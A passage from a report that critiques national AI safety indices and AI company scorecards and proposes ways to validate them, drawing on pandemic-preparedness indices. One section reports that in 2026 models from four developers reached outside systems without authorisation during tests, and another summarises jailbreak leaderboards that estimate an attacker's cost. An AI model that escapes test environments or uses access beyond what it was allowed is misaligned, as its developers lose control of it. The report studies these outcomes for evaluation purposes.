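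The index counts DeepMind as British in one pillar, which raises the UK's score. In the participation pillar, however, it marks the UK as absent from the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit, although Google, which owns DeepMind, signed them.

The index counts nine of the 40 countries as having an AI safety institution, but one of the nine, Argentina's, is a unit that uses AI to fight crime, which is a different job from checking whether AI is safe. It is called the "Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security", and the source given for it is a government notice about new tools against cybercrime. Argentina ranks 13th, just ahead of Italy and India, although it took part in none of the ten international activities and has no law or framework on the index's list.

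Ranks in the lower part of the table also mean little, because the 22 countries from Argentina in 13th place to Finland in 34th are within eight points of one another.

### Three broader indices

The AGILE Index 2025, by Zeng and colleagues, comes from the same team in Beijing and also covers 40 countries. It sorts them into three tiers: above 60 points (including China, the United States and Germany), from 50 to 60 (including the Netherlands and Sweden) and below 50. Its four equally weighted pillars are AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. The development pillar counts resources such as data centres, supercomputers and private investment, so a quarter of the total rewards a country for having a big AI industry. The effectiveness pillar includes how much the public trusts AI and how willing firms are to adopt it. Trust and willingness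 to adopt may help AI spread, but people can trust products that aren't safe.

According to the EU-Africa Chamber, one local expert in each of the 135 countries gathered evidence for the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, covering AI in public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion, labour and skills, and trust and safety. A local expert can find documents that researchers in Beijing or London would miss. But with only one expert per country, it is hard to tell whether a low score means that the government has few safeguards or that the expert searched less thoroughly. V-Dem reduces this problem by having some experts rate several countries.

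Oxford Insights' current Government AI Readiness Index (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) rates how far governments can "harness AI to benefit the public". Two of its six pillars touch on safety. The governance pillar covers principles and rules that protect people's rights, and the resilience pillar includes preparing for new risks to national security. The other four cover policy capacity, infrastructure, public-sector use of AI, and the development and spread of AI in the economy, so the total mostly reflects readiness to adopt AI.

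A country's rank can depend more on what an index measures than on what its government does. Norway ranks first of 135 countries on responsible AI but 28th of 40 on the *Global Index for AI Safety*. It has no safety institute on the safety index's list and took part in only one of the index's ten international activities.

Errors in the scoring can also change countries' ranks. Oxford Insights replaced its December 2025 report a month later because the first version contained incorrect scores and rankings. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*, had reported China in 6th place, South Korea in 8th and the Philippines in 49th. In the corrected version, China is 8th, South Korea 5th and the Philippines 43rd. The corrected text still says that the Philippines rose seven places, though a rise to 43rd from the same starting point would be 13 places.

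### Who makes the indices

| Index | Makers | Mainly measures | First place | Makers' country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Index for AI Safety*, February 2025 | Research institutes in Beijing | Safety activity | United States | China, 3rd of 40 |
| AGILE Index, July 2025 | The same team | AI development and governance | China | China, 1st of 40 |
| Government AI Readiness Index, January 2026 | Oxford Insights, London | Readiness to adopt AI | United States | UK, 3rd of 195 |
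| Global Index on Responsible AI, July 2026 | Global Center on AI Governance, South Africa | Protection of human rights | Norway | South Africa, not among the six African countries above the world average |
| Global AI governance index, July 2026 | A centre at Fudan University, Shanghai | AI governance | United States | China, 2nd |

The newest index, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), credits China with balanced growth and responsible governance. Four of the five indices therefore place their makers' country in the top three.

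China and the UK are large AI powers and would do well on many reasonable lists, though favouritism may also help explain their ranks. China does rank lower outside its own indices, at 8th with Oxford Insights and below 38th on responsible AI. (Nigeria is 38th with a higher score, as Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* notes.) But Singapore, which makes none of these indices, shows the same pattern. It is 6th in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, 7th with Oxford Insights and also below 38th on responsible AI. Much of China's fall therefore probably comes from differences in what the indices measure. Iida and colleagues even think their own index ranks China too low, because outsiders have trouble finding out how its government uses AI.

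Ties to governments still deserve attention. Chinese national and city science programmes funded both of the Beijing team's indices, and the team's leader, Yi Zeng, sits on a national AI governance committee. The British and Canadian governments helped fund the Global Index on Responsible AI.

AGILE's account of how China overtook the United States in 2025 also has a gap in it. Zeng and colleagues put the change down mainly to the repeal of a US executive order on AI safety, which left the country with only draft legislation and a lower mark for AI law. Their methods appendix, however, uses the United States as its example of a country with a law in force and full marks. Even if the mark did fall from 100 to 50, the cost was small. The indicator is one of three in its dimension, the dimension is one of seven in its pillar, and the pillar is one of four:

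50 ÷ 3 ÷ 7 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.6 points out of 100

That is enough to swap two countries only if their scores were already close. The 2025 edition also added indicators for public trust in AI and expectations of it. Chinese respondents are much more positive about AI than Americans, so the new indicators may have contributed as much to the swap as the executive order did.

### Laws on paper

AGILE gives a country 100 points for a comprehensive AI law in force, 50 for a draft or a law that has yet to take effect, and 0 for neither. The score does not depend on whether anyone enforces the law. The World Bank's former Doing Business ranking had a similar weakness, since it relied heavily on rules as written.

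The *Global Index for AI Safety* uses a looser standard for what counts as a law. Its list includes bills, such as a South African one from 2017 and, as the entry for the United States, a cybersecurity bill from the 2015–16 Congress. The index acknowledges that most of the laws it found concern cybersecurity or information security and that few target AI safety. Its summary also names New Zealand as one of nine countries with both a law and a framework, but its appendix shows no law for New Zealand and shows both a law and a framework for Singapore.

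Indices can even disagree about whether a law exists. Peru comes last in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which lists no law or framework for it. Zeng and colleagues describe it as drafting an AI law, and Iida and colleagues list it among countries that already have one. The Oxford Insights report is later, which may explain some of the disagreement, but a reader who looked up Peru in only one index would not know that the others differ.

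The second Global Index on Responsible AI deals with enforcement best, because it separates a policy from evidence that the government is carrying it out. It found such evidence in 55% of cases where a country had an active framework, but the figure for the Global South was 45%. African governments had implemented 66% of their frameworks on labour and skills but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. An index that counted documents would treat both groups of frameworks alike. The new distinction also makes scores hard to compare with those in the first edition. I amsterdam's *Netherlands ranks #1 in the new Global Index on Responsible AI* reported that the Netherlands came first in that edition with 86.16, and it is now fifth with 69.58.

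Implementation is a lower bar than enforcement, since a budget, a programme or a consultation can count even if the regulator never inspects anyone. Better evidence would be the number of inspections, the orders and fines that followed, and the number of qualified staff the regulator employs. Fines alone would mislead, because companies that obey the law are rarely fined.

### Incidents counted against countries

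Both of the Beijing team's indices give a country a lower score if it has more AI incidents. They take the figures from databases that rely largely on news coverage, so a country with many journalists and a free press tends to have more incidents on record than a secretive one where just as many occur. The United States accounted for 27% of the incidents recorded in 2024. AGILE also considers incidents relative to the size of the economy, but this doesn't correct for differences in reporting.

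The incident count has a surprisingly large weight in AGILE. It is the only indicator of AI risk exposure, which makes up half of the governance environment pillar, so it determines 12.5% of a country's total score, compared with about 1.2% for a comprehensive AI law. If a country's incident score got worse by 10 points, its total would fall by 1.25 points, slightly more than it would gain by going from no AI law to one in force. A government could therefore lower its own score by setting up a public register of AI accidents.

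Fairer scoring would give credit for a working incident-reporting system, with the number of incidents published next to the score but not counted in it.

### Size, wealth and exposure

The United States and China produced 57% of the AI safety papers from the 40 countries in the *Global Index for AI Safety*. The index's description of its method mentions no adjustment for population. Singapore published 745 papers and the United States 9,319, but Singapore has only about six million people and published over four times as many per person. AGILE accounts for country size better by averaging a country's score for the total with its score for the total per person or relative to GDP. Neither approach shows whether a government acted on the research.

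Many of AGILE's scores are also relative to other countries. Its basic formula is

score = 50 + 25 × (*x* − μ) ÷ σ

where *x* is the country's figure, μ is the average for all countries and σ measures how widely they spread. AGILE then cuts off anything below 0 or above 100, and repeats the calculation for indicators on which a few countries are far ahead. Suppose the average is 500 papers and σ is 400. A country with 900 papers scores 75. If the average rises to 700 the next year and nothing else changes, the same 900 papers earn 62.5. The formula is reasonable for a ranking, but it can't show whether a country has made progress.

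Richer countries tend to score higher on AGILE. High-income countries average 48 points for AI development and 58 for governance instruments, compared with 24 and 38 for other countries. Part of this gap must reflect real capacity, since institutes and regulators cost money. But a scale that gives points for data centres would favour rich countries even if they governed AI no better than poor ones.

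Countries also need different safeguards. Iida and colleagues distinguish "model makers", the few countries able to build the most advanced AI, from "model takers", which manage its effects on their societies. Peru has little use for a laboratory that tests unreleased frontier models, because no company there is building such models. It has more use for rules on how its hospitals and police buy AI, and for people who can respond when an imported system fails. The *Global Index for AI Safety* scores both kinds of country against the same list.

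AGILE states a good principle for dealing with this, that "the level of governance should match the level of development", but its formula adds the two together instead of comparing them. Suppose two countries each score 50 for governance, but one scores 90 for AI development and the other 30. A simple average gives the first 70 and the second 40, although the first country's governance lags far behind its industry and the second's is ahead of it. Subtracting development from governance would fit the principle better, but it would overrate countries with hardly any AI. A more practical solution is a short list of safeguards that every country needs and a second list only for those that host frontier developers.

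### Federal law, missing data and old evidence

Some important rules are made above or below the national level. AGILE counts EU law as the national law of each member state but excludes state and provincial laws. France therefore gets full marks for an EU act, while the United States gets nothing for California's SB 53, which Iida and colleagues describe as the country's first regulation of frontier AI. Leaving out local laws usually makes sense, because they cover only part of a country. But several of the leading developers are based in California, so for frontier safety it would be better to consider what share of a country's developers a law covers.

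Missing data can also affect the largest countries. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* scores central governments on their survey answers, and has no 2025 figures for Germany or the United States because neither took part. AGILE estimates missing figures. If the previous year's figure is available, AGILE updates it on the assumption that the country changed at the average rate for all countries. Otherwise it uses the country's score on related indicators, on the assumption that the government performs about as well on the missing indicator.

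Even complete evidence is often old by the time an index is published. The evidence for the Global Index on Responsible AI ends in September 2025, and Financial Nigeria dates its release to 8 July 2026, nine months later. Most of the data collection for AGILE ended in March 2025, and the index was published that July. South Korea received 50 points for its AI law because the law was not due to take effect until January 2026, so the score was due to be out of date six months after publication. AGILE's figures on firms' willingness to adopt AI date from 2022, before most firms had tried a chatbot.

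### What governments can learn from them

Despite these faults, national indices are useful for finding what is missing. Norway's government can do little with a total of 22.8, but it can respond to a blank under "national safety institution" by creating one or explaining why Norway doesn't need one. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) defends such indices by arguing that good regulation depends on good information.

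The most useful findings are specific. Only 18% of the countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI require governments to disclose the algorithms they use, the weakest indicator in the index. In sub-Saharan Africa, Iida and colleagues found 13 countries whose AI strategies promise to monitor risks, but only four with a detailed method for assessing them. Writing such a method is a clear next step for the other nine. Officials can also use a regional comparison to see which neighbours have already done this work and could share it.

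Such lists identify missing institutions more reliably than they measure the quality of existing ones. A safety institute with three employees and no access to any model would still be listed. Health preparedness scores raise the same doubt, because institutions that exist on paper may not work in an emergency.

### Why the UK and France change places

The *Global Index for AI Safety* puts the UK six places ahead of France, while Oxford Insights puts France one place ahead of the UK.

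| | UK | France |
|---|---|---|
| ***Global Index for AI Safety*** | **74.6 (2nd)** | **54.5 (8th)** |
| Institutions | AI Safety Institute; Laboratory for AI Security Research | An AI evaluation centre |
| Law | Online Safety Act 2023 | None listed |
| Framework | Inspect, a tool for testing models | A self-assessment guide |
| AI safety papers | 1,772 | 729 |
| International activities | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
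| Company grade for existential safety | D (Google DeepMind) | None |
| **Oxford Insights** | **77.75 (3rd)** | **80.81 (2nd)** |
| Policy capacity | 100.00 | 77.50 |
| Governance | 92.27 | 90.00 |
| AI infrastructure | 72.49 | 76.27 |
| Public sector adoption | 68.93 | 97.18 |
| Development and diffusion | 68.46 | 68.20 |
| Resilience | 83.30 | 88.63 |

France's lead over the UK in Oxford Insights' scores depends on the public sector adoption pillar, which covers how far a government tries out AI in its own services and expands what works. Without that pillar, the UK would average 83.3 and France 80.1, though this is approximate because Oxford Insights' totals are not plain averages of the pillars. On the two pillars closest to safety, the UK scores slightly higher for governance and France for resilience.

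The UK's 20-point lead over France on the other index has several causes, some of which reflect real differences more clearly than others. The UK has more safety papers, which is a real difference because the two countries have similar populations. Its lead in international activities is less solid, because it comes from counting three meetings of one series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, separately. If the index counted the series once, the UK and France would each have seven out of eight.

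The law indicator is the most doubtful. The UK gets credit for an act that mainly concerns harmful content on websites and apps, while France gets none for the EU's AI Act. The same team gave France full marks for the EU act in AGILE five months later. If the *Global Index for AI Safety* weights its pillars and their parts equally, as AGILE does, full marks for law would add 100 ÷ 2 ÷ 6 = 8.3 points to France's score. France would then have 62.8 and overtake Canada for 7th place, but remain well behind the UK.

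### Rating one power from 1 to 5

Neither the *Global Index for AI Safety* nor AGILE has an indicator for whether a government can examine a dangerous model before its public release, so neither total would help someone who wants to know this. A separate scale for it could look like this.

| Level | What a public body can do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing before release that the public can't do | A documented search of the law and of the body's publications |
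| 2 | Test models that developers choose to share | An agreement with a developer, or test results dated before a release |
| 3 | Demand access by law in certain cases, such as after a warning of serious risk | A law in force that names the body and the cases |
| 4 | Inspect any frontier model before release | The same for all frontier models, plus qualified staff and a record of at least one inspection |
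| 5 | Delay or stop a release after inspecting the model | Published decisions, and proof that developers must wait for them |

The UK is at level 2. Its AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models before release by agreement with developers, but no law requires them to cooperate.

France's level depends on whether the EU's powers count. The evidence in the *Global Index for AI Safety* is a 2024 agreement between two French research bodies that aimed to set up an evaluation programme. An agreement to start a programme doesn't show that anyone has tested an unreleased model, so on that evidence France's own institutions are at level 1. However, the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it in certain cases. France could therefore be at level 3, with the note "power held by the EU", once a rater has confirmed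 that these provisions are in force, since the act takes effect in stages.

The scale rates legal powers, so the EU's higher level would not mean that more models get tested. British staff might examine several models a year at developers' invitation while the Commission never uses its power. The number of models examined before release should therefore have its own column, where the UK would rank higher for as long as developers keep agreeing to the tests.

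## Checking scores against safety outcomes

Even with careful calibration and weighting, showing that a company with a higher score is safer requires evidence from outside the scorecard. Researchers who validate tests check whether a score agrees with independent measures, whether it separates known good cases from known bad ones, and whether it predicts later events.

### Evidence from outside the scorecard

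Agreement between two measures is most convincing when they share neither raters nor sources. The scores from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute agree fairly well, but they use overlapping criteria and evidence, so they could also share mistakes. Comparing either set of scores with tests of the companies' models would be more informative. A good score should also correlate only weakly with qualities it isn't meant to measure. For example, SaferAI's scores would be less credible if they closely tracked the length of companies' frameworks.

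One way to check a rating is to see whether it separates cases already known to differ, as a reading test should separate ten-year-olds from graduates. This is hard to do for AI companies because there is no agreed list of safe and unsafe ones. A publisher could create its own cases by asking specialists to write two versions of a real safety framework, one clearly better and one with the firm commitments removed, and mixing them in with the real frameworks that raters score. This would show whether raters notice the difference in the text, but not whether the better text makes models safer. A similar test happened by accident when several leading companies loosened their pledges to pause, and their grades hardly changed.

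Prediction is the most convincing of the three, because raters can't adjust scores they have already recorded to fit what happens next. The study of software defects and maturity levels came close to this, but a better precedent for rare disasters comes from public health, where COVID-19 tested two sets of preparedness scores.

### Two scores for pandemic preparedness

The Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a World Health Organization (WHO) programme, rates how well a country can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It covers 19 technical areas, such as laboratories and surveillance, and gives each indicator a level from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* describes how local experts first rate their own country, and then a team of outside specialists visits to evaluate it. Countries volunteer to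 be evaluated, and WHO didn't intend the scores to be used to compare countries.

The Global Health Security Index (GHS Index) is meant for comparing countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. Its researchers use public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries and turn the answers into a score out of 100. It therefore works like most AI scorecards, while the JEE works somewhat like an audit. The first edition came out in October 2019, about two months before WHO learned of the first cases of COVID-19, and ranked the United States first with a score of 83.5.

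### Higher scores, more deaths

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared both scores with the COVID-19 deaths per million that countries had reported by 1 July 2020. The correlation with deaths was 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE, so countries rated as better prepared tended to report more deaths. After adjustment for other differences between countries, neither score predicted deaths, but the share of people aged 65 and over did. Each extra percentage point in that share was associated with about 10% more deaths.

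Neither score predicted later deaths in this study, even though the two had a correlation of 0.82. Anyone who had checked them only against each other in 2019 would have found that correlation reassuring.

Haider and colleagues also looked at how quickly countries found their first case. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had reported cases imported from China. Those rated "most prepared" on the GHS Index took a median of 26 days from the end of December, compared with 30 for the middle group and 27 for the two least prepared countries. Timing depended mainly on how many infected air passengers a country was likely to receive, and the GHS scores explained little beyond that.

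Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, got different results for familiar diseases and for COVID-19. They converted the JEE scores of 91 countries to percentages. Each extra percentage point went with about 3% fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019, after adjustment for age, wealth, access to health care and other differences. For COVID-19, higher scores went with more deaths three months into the pandemic and had no clear relationship with deaths after six or twelve months. (The abstract gives the twelve-month coefficient as −0.03, but the detailed results give +0.03 with a matching margin of error, so the minus sign is probably a slip.)

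Jain and colleagues conclude that the JEE may suit small outbreaks of known diseases better than pandemics of new ones. They suggest this is partly because it mainly checks whether policies and systems exist, and much less how good they are or how fast a country can expand them. SaferAI's marks for capability thresholds have the same limitation.

The date of the comparison also mattered. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) studied the major countries of the European Union plus the UK. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between their GHS Index scores and deaths per person was +0.52, probably because the virus first reached busy travel hubs, many of which are in rich countries with high scores. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per person. But most researchers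 had published by then, and *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that most attempts to check the index found that it had failed its first real test.

### Adjusting for age and uncounted deaths

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, suspected that the early results came from poor comparisons. Countries with weak health systems miss many deaths, and they also tend to have young populations, which COVID-19 kills less often. So the researchers replaced reported deaths with estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. They then divided these by the number that each country's age structure would lead one to expect:

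comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (*u*<sub>*i*</sub> × *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is the COVID-19 death rate for age group *i* in the United States, the reference country, and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of people in that age group in the country being studied. A ratio above 1 means the country being studied had more deaths than it would have had at American death rates.

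The next table shows how much this can change a comparison. It uses two invented countries with 10 million people each, and reference death rates of 50 per 100,000 for people under 65 and 1,000 per 100,000 for everyone else.

| | Well-prepared country | Poorly prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 65 and over | 2 million | 0.5 million |
| Reported deaths | 16,000 | 3,000 |
| Excess deaths | 18,000 | 12,000 |
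| Deaths expected from age structure | 4,000 + 20,000 = 24,000 | 4,750 + 5,000 = 9,750 |
| Comparative mortality ratio | 0.75 | 1.23 |

The well-prepared country did more than five times worse on reported deaths. Including unreported deaths reduces the gap to a factor of one and a half, and adjusting for age shows that the well-prepared country did better.

Something similar happened with the real data. Across 183 countries, the correlation between the GHS Index and excess deaths was +0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it. The adjusted correlation is moderate at best, accounting for only about 15% of the variation between countries. When Ledesma and colleagues also allowed for national income, each extra five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The United States had the highest score on the index but only the 41st lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries.

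The result also depends on the source of the excess-death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they switched to those from WHO or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. They point out that those two sources rely more heavily on reported deaths, so undercounting may again have affected the result. But many countries don't record deaths well enough to count the excess directly, so researchers estimate it from other facts about the country. If those facts overlap with preparedness, the estimation method could create part of the relationship.

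There is better evidence that preparedness affects how completely countries count deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimated that high-income countries reported 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and countries in sub-Saharan Africa only 9%. A 10% higher GHS Index score was associated with death records about 11% more complete. The early studies had therefore used an outcome that looked worse as preparedness improved, because better-prepared countries recorded more of their deaths.

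Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, then analysed islands separately, because islands could close their borders. They used the 2019 scores, which nobody could have adjusted in response to the pandemic, and controlled for income and corruption. Outside the islands, higher scores predicted fewer deaths. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score ten points higher would mean about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000. On the islands, the scores did not predict mortality, which averaged 59 per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere. The index gave little weight to border control, which had protected the islands.

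### Choosing outcomes and confounders

A confounder affects both the score and the outcome, creating a misleading relationship between them. Age is an example, since richer countries tend to have both older populations and higher scores. Researchers should adjust for age, because preparing for a pandemic does not make a population older.

Testing is different because good testing is one way preparedness is supposed to save lives. Jain and colleagues adjusted their twelve-month results for the share of tests that were positive, a sign of how much testing a country did. If well-prepared countries did better because they tested more, this adjustment removed part of the benefit the study was meant to detect.

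Income is the hardest factor to account for, because rich countries can buy laboratories and surveillance, which raise their scores, as well as hospital beds and vaccines, which save lives whatever the score. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that higher GHS Index scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 across 59 countries. When they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the index works better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries. That may be right, but splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves fewer countries and less variation in each, which makes even a real relationship harder to detect.

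An insurer only needs the score to predict deaths, whatever the reason. A health minister wants to know whether raising the score would save lives, and it might not if the score mainly reflects how well the country is run. The 2023 results of Ledesma and colleagues give the minister some reason to worry. A single item on government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the mortality ratio, much stronger than the −0.39 for the whole index. The JEE doesn't cover government effectiveness.

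People can find a study to support almost any view because there are so many defensible choices of date, death estimate and comparison group. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, states that studies "found no association between preparedness measures and outcomes". According to the GHS Index website, the 2023 study showed that the "vast majority" of countries with strong capacity had lower mortality than less prepared ones, but a moderate correlation can't support that claim. Some of that study's researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index. The later evidence suggests that the index carries some information about deaths, at least outside the islands, but researchers found this only after learning which adjustments were needed. A test of AI scores would be more convincing if its designers chose the adjustments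 in advance.

### The 2026 incidents

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each acknowledged that their models had reached outside systems without authorisation during tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold the first three places in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, and Meta is fourth. If the other five companies had no such incidents, the raw data would suggest that high scores go with less safety. Four companies picked at random from the nine would be the top four only once in 126 times, so chance is a poor explanation.

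However, the comparison has the same faults as the early COVID-19 studies. A more capable model is more likely to find a way out of a test, much as an older population is more likely to die of the virus. Companies that run more tests give their models more opportunities to escape, and those that monitor and disclose more report incidents that others miss or don't disclose. Suppose one developer runs 20,000 tests in which a model could reach a network, has four incidents and reports them all. Another runs 1,000 such tests, has one incident and doesn't report it. The second developer's incident rate is five times as high, but its public record shows no incidents.

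Greater exposure doesn't clear the leading companies. It is still only a plausible explanation, because no public figures show how many such tests each AI developer ran, whereas health researchers could look up how old each country's population was. Developers also choose their exposure in a way that countries don't choose their age structure. The rate per test measures how careful a company is each time, and the total measures how much danger it created, so a company's rate could improve every year while its total got worse.

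The choice of score to compare with the incidents also matters. The overall grade includes watermarks and codes of practice, which have little to do with losing control of a model in a test. The closest match in the index is the existential safety domain, which has an indicator for monitoring and controlling models inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ there, Google DeepMind a D and Meta an F. The panel had already judged these companies weak in this area, so the incidents don't contradict its judgement. They don't confirm it either, because the five companies below them all got an F in the same domain.

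Comparing grades from future editions with these events can't show whether the grades predict safety outcomes. The index now has an indicator for major safety incidents, so raters who learn of an incident can lower the company's grade, which will then appear to match the outcome it was supposed to predict.

### Scores compared with model behaviour

Tests of the models themselves avoid the problem of disclosure, since an outside group can run the same test on every company's product. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, reports how well the safeguards of four leading models resisted attempts to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a method that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

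| Company | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | SaferAI, December 2025 | Model tested | Estimated cost to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,000; no method found |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,000; no method found |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects |

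Both scorecards put the four companies in an order that fits the test results. SaferAI published its marks seven months before the results, so the results couldn't have influenced them. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a scorecard that ranked the companies at random would have fitted the results one time in twelve. Anthropic and OpenAI tied on the tests, so two of the 24 possible orders would have fitted.

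The gaps between companies' scores match the test results less well. On the institute's scale, Google DeepMind is close behind OpenAI and far ahead of xAI, but in FAR.AI's test Google's model was much nearer to xAI's. SaferAI's largest gap, like the test's, is between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. With only four companies, this may be a coincidence, and neither the institute nor SaferAI claims that the gaps between its scores correspond to dollars.

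The institute's overall score also partly depends on such tests, because four of the nine indicators in its current harms domain are published benchmarks of model safety. The grades for safety frameworks and for governance mostly avoid this overlap, and the four companies keep the same order on each. Elsewhere in the index, model behaviour and company policies do not always match. Reviewers called Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results stronger than expected, but the company has no published safety framework and got a D− overall.

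*CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the security company research arm F5 Labs, places Grok 4.7 third with 93.31 points, behind two of Anthropic's models, but FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 the weakest of the four it tested. xAI may have strengthened its safeguards between the two versions, or the tests may measure different things. Someone could cite FAR.AI to support xAI's F grade or F5 Labs to dispute it. A behavioural test therefore needs evidence of its own validity before anyone uses it to judge a scorecard.

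Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a broader measure, covering 56 models, in December. It combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first. The index tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models without the filters developers might add. This reflects what a determined attacker would face, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. But it makes the index a poor measure of how an open developer protects people who use its own website, so comparisons with company grades should treat open and closed developers separately. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Naver, all of which SaferAI rates, helped with the list of risks behind the index.

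The same caution applies to a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences between leading models, with open ones doing worst. This broadly agrees with the Future of Life Institute's index, where Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all release open models, take four of the bottom five places. However, the institute's indicator on fine-tuning already counts against open developers, so it would be more useful to check whether those with better grades among them also have better-behaved agents.

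Most of these tests examine what a model does when a user asks for something harmful, while the 2026 incidents were about whether developers could control their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest safeguards in FAR.AI's test and still reported incidents, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

### A predictive test for AI scorecards

A publisher could test its scorecard properly within a year or two, using the following steps:

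1. Fix the scores. The publisher deposits each company's overall and domain scores with a third party, along with the date on which it stopped collecting evidence. Only later events count.
2. State the predictions. These should match domains to outcomes, for example that a higher mark for internal control will go with fewer uncontrolled actions in tests.
3. Define the outcomes, who will record them and how to adjust for exposure.
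4. Choose the analysis, including what result would count against the scorecard.
5. Have someone without a stake in the scorecard carry out the analysis, and publish the result whatever it is.

The outcomes could look like this.

| Outcome | Who records it | Adjustment for exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of safeguards in each new flagship model | One outside group, using the same test for all | Compare models of similar ability |
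| Unauthorised access to outside systems during tests | An auditor who can read the company's logs | Incidents per 1,000 tests in which access was possible |
| Days from discovering a serious incident to disclosing it | An auditor or regulator | Include only companies that had an incident |
| Safety results published by launch day | Anyone | Share of major releases |

The first and last of these need no cooperation from the companies, so a publisher could start with them. The second is the most relevant to loss of control, but using it without an auditor would repeat the mistake of counting only reported deaths. The auditor would also have to use one definition of an incident for every company and record each incident's severity, since a harmless connection shouldn't count as much as a damaging break-in.

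The small number of companies limits what any such test can find. If the true correlation were as strong as the one between the GHS Index and adjusted deaths, a study of nine companies would detect it only about one time in six. A reliable study would need about 50. Using model releases instead of companies helps less than one might hope, because releases from the same company resemble each other. With nine companies, five releases each and a correlation of 0.6 between releases from the same company, the 45 releases are worth about

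45 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 13

independent ones.

With only nine companies, a simple count is better than an elaborate model. The companies form 36 pairs, and the analyst can count the pairs in which the higher-scoring company had the better outcome. This uses only the order of the scores. If there are no ties, random scores would be right in about 18 pairs on average, and in 27 or more only about 4% of the time. A publisher could announce 27 as its target. Missing it once would not show that the scorecard is worthless, but missing it in several editions would be hard to dismiss.

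The analyst should also test a much simpler measure, such as the number of safety staff or the company's record in the previous year, and count how many pairs it gets right. A scorecard with dozens of indicators should at least beat a single one, but the whole GHS Index did worse than the government effectiveness item. It is also useful to compare each company with its own past. If companies have fewer incidents per test after their scores rise, lasting differences such as size or nationality can't explain the drop, although growing capabilities still could.

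Passing this test would show only that a scorecard predicts fairly ordinary failures. Higher JEE scores were associated with fewer deaths from familiar diseases but did not predict deaths from a new one. An AI company could similarly become good at preventing familiar incidents and remain unprepared for a kind nobody has seen. For some evidence on this, the analyst could report results separately for types of incident that first appeared after the publisher fixed its scores.

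## How publishing scores changes what is scored

Publishers usually want their scores to change behaviour as well as describe it. When SaferAI released its first ratings, its founder told Chow that they might press companies to improve their internal processes. But a company can also improve its score without changing its practices. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to push it in one direction.

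According to *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019), a rated country comes under pressure because investors use the score to decide where to put money, voters and local firms compare their government with others, and officials worry that a bad result will make them look incompetent. For AI developers, Stelling and colleagues point to pressure from potential hires and regulators.

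### Governments and the Doing Business ranking

Doshi and colleagues studied the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, which is unusually good evidence because it ran for many years and governments cared about it. It measured the time and money small and medium-sized firms needed to comply with regulations, such as the number of days needed to register a business. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* says that from 2006 the Bank ranked every country it covered, eventually 190 of them.

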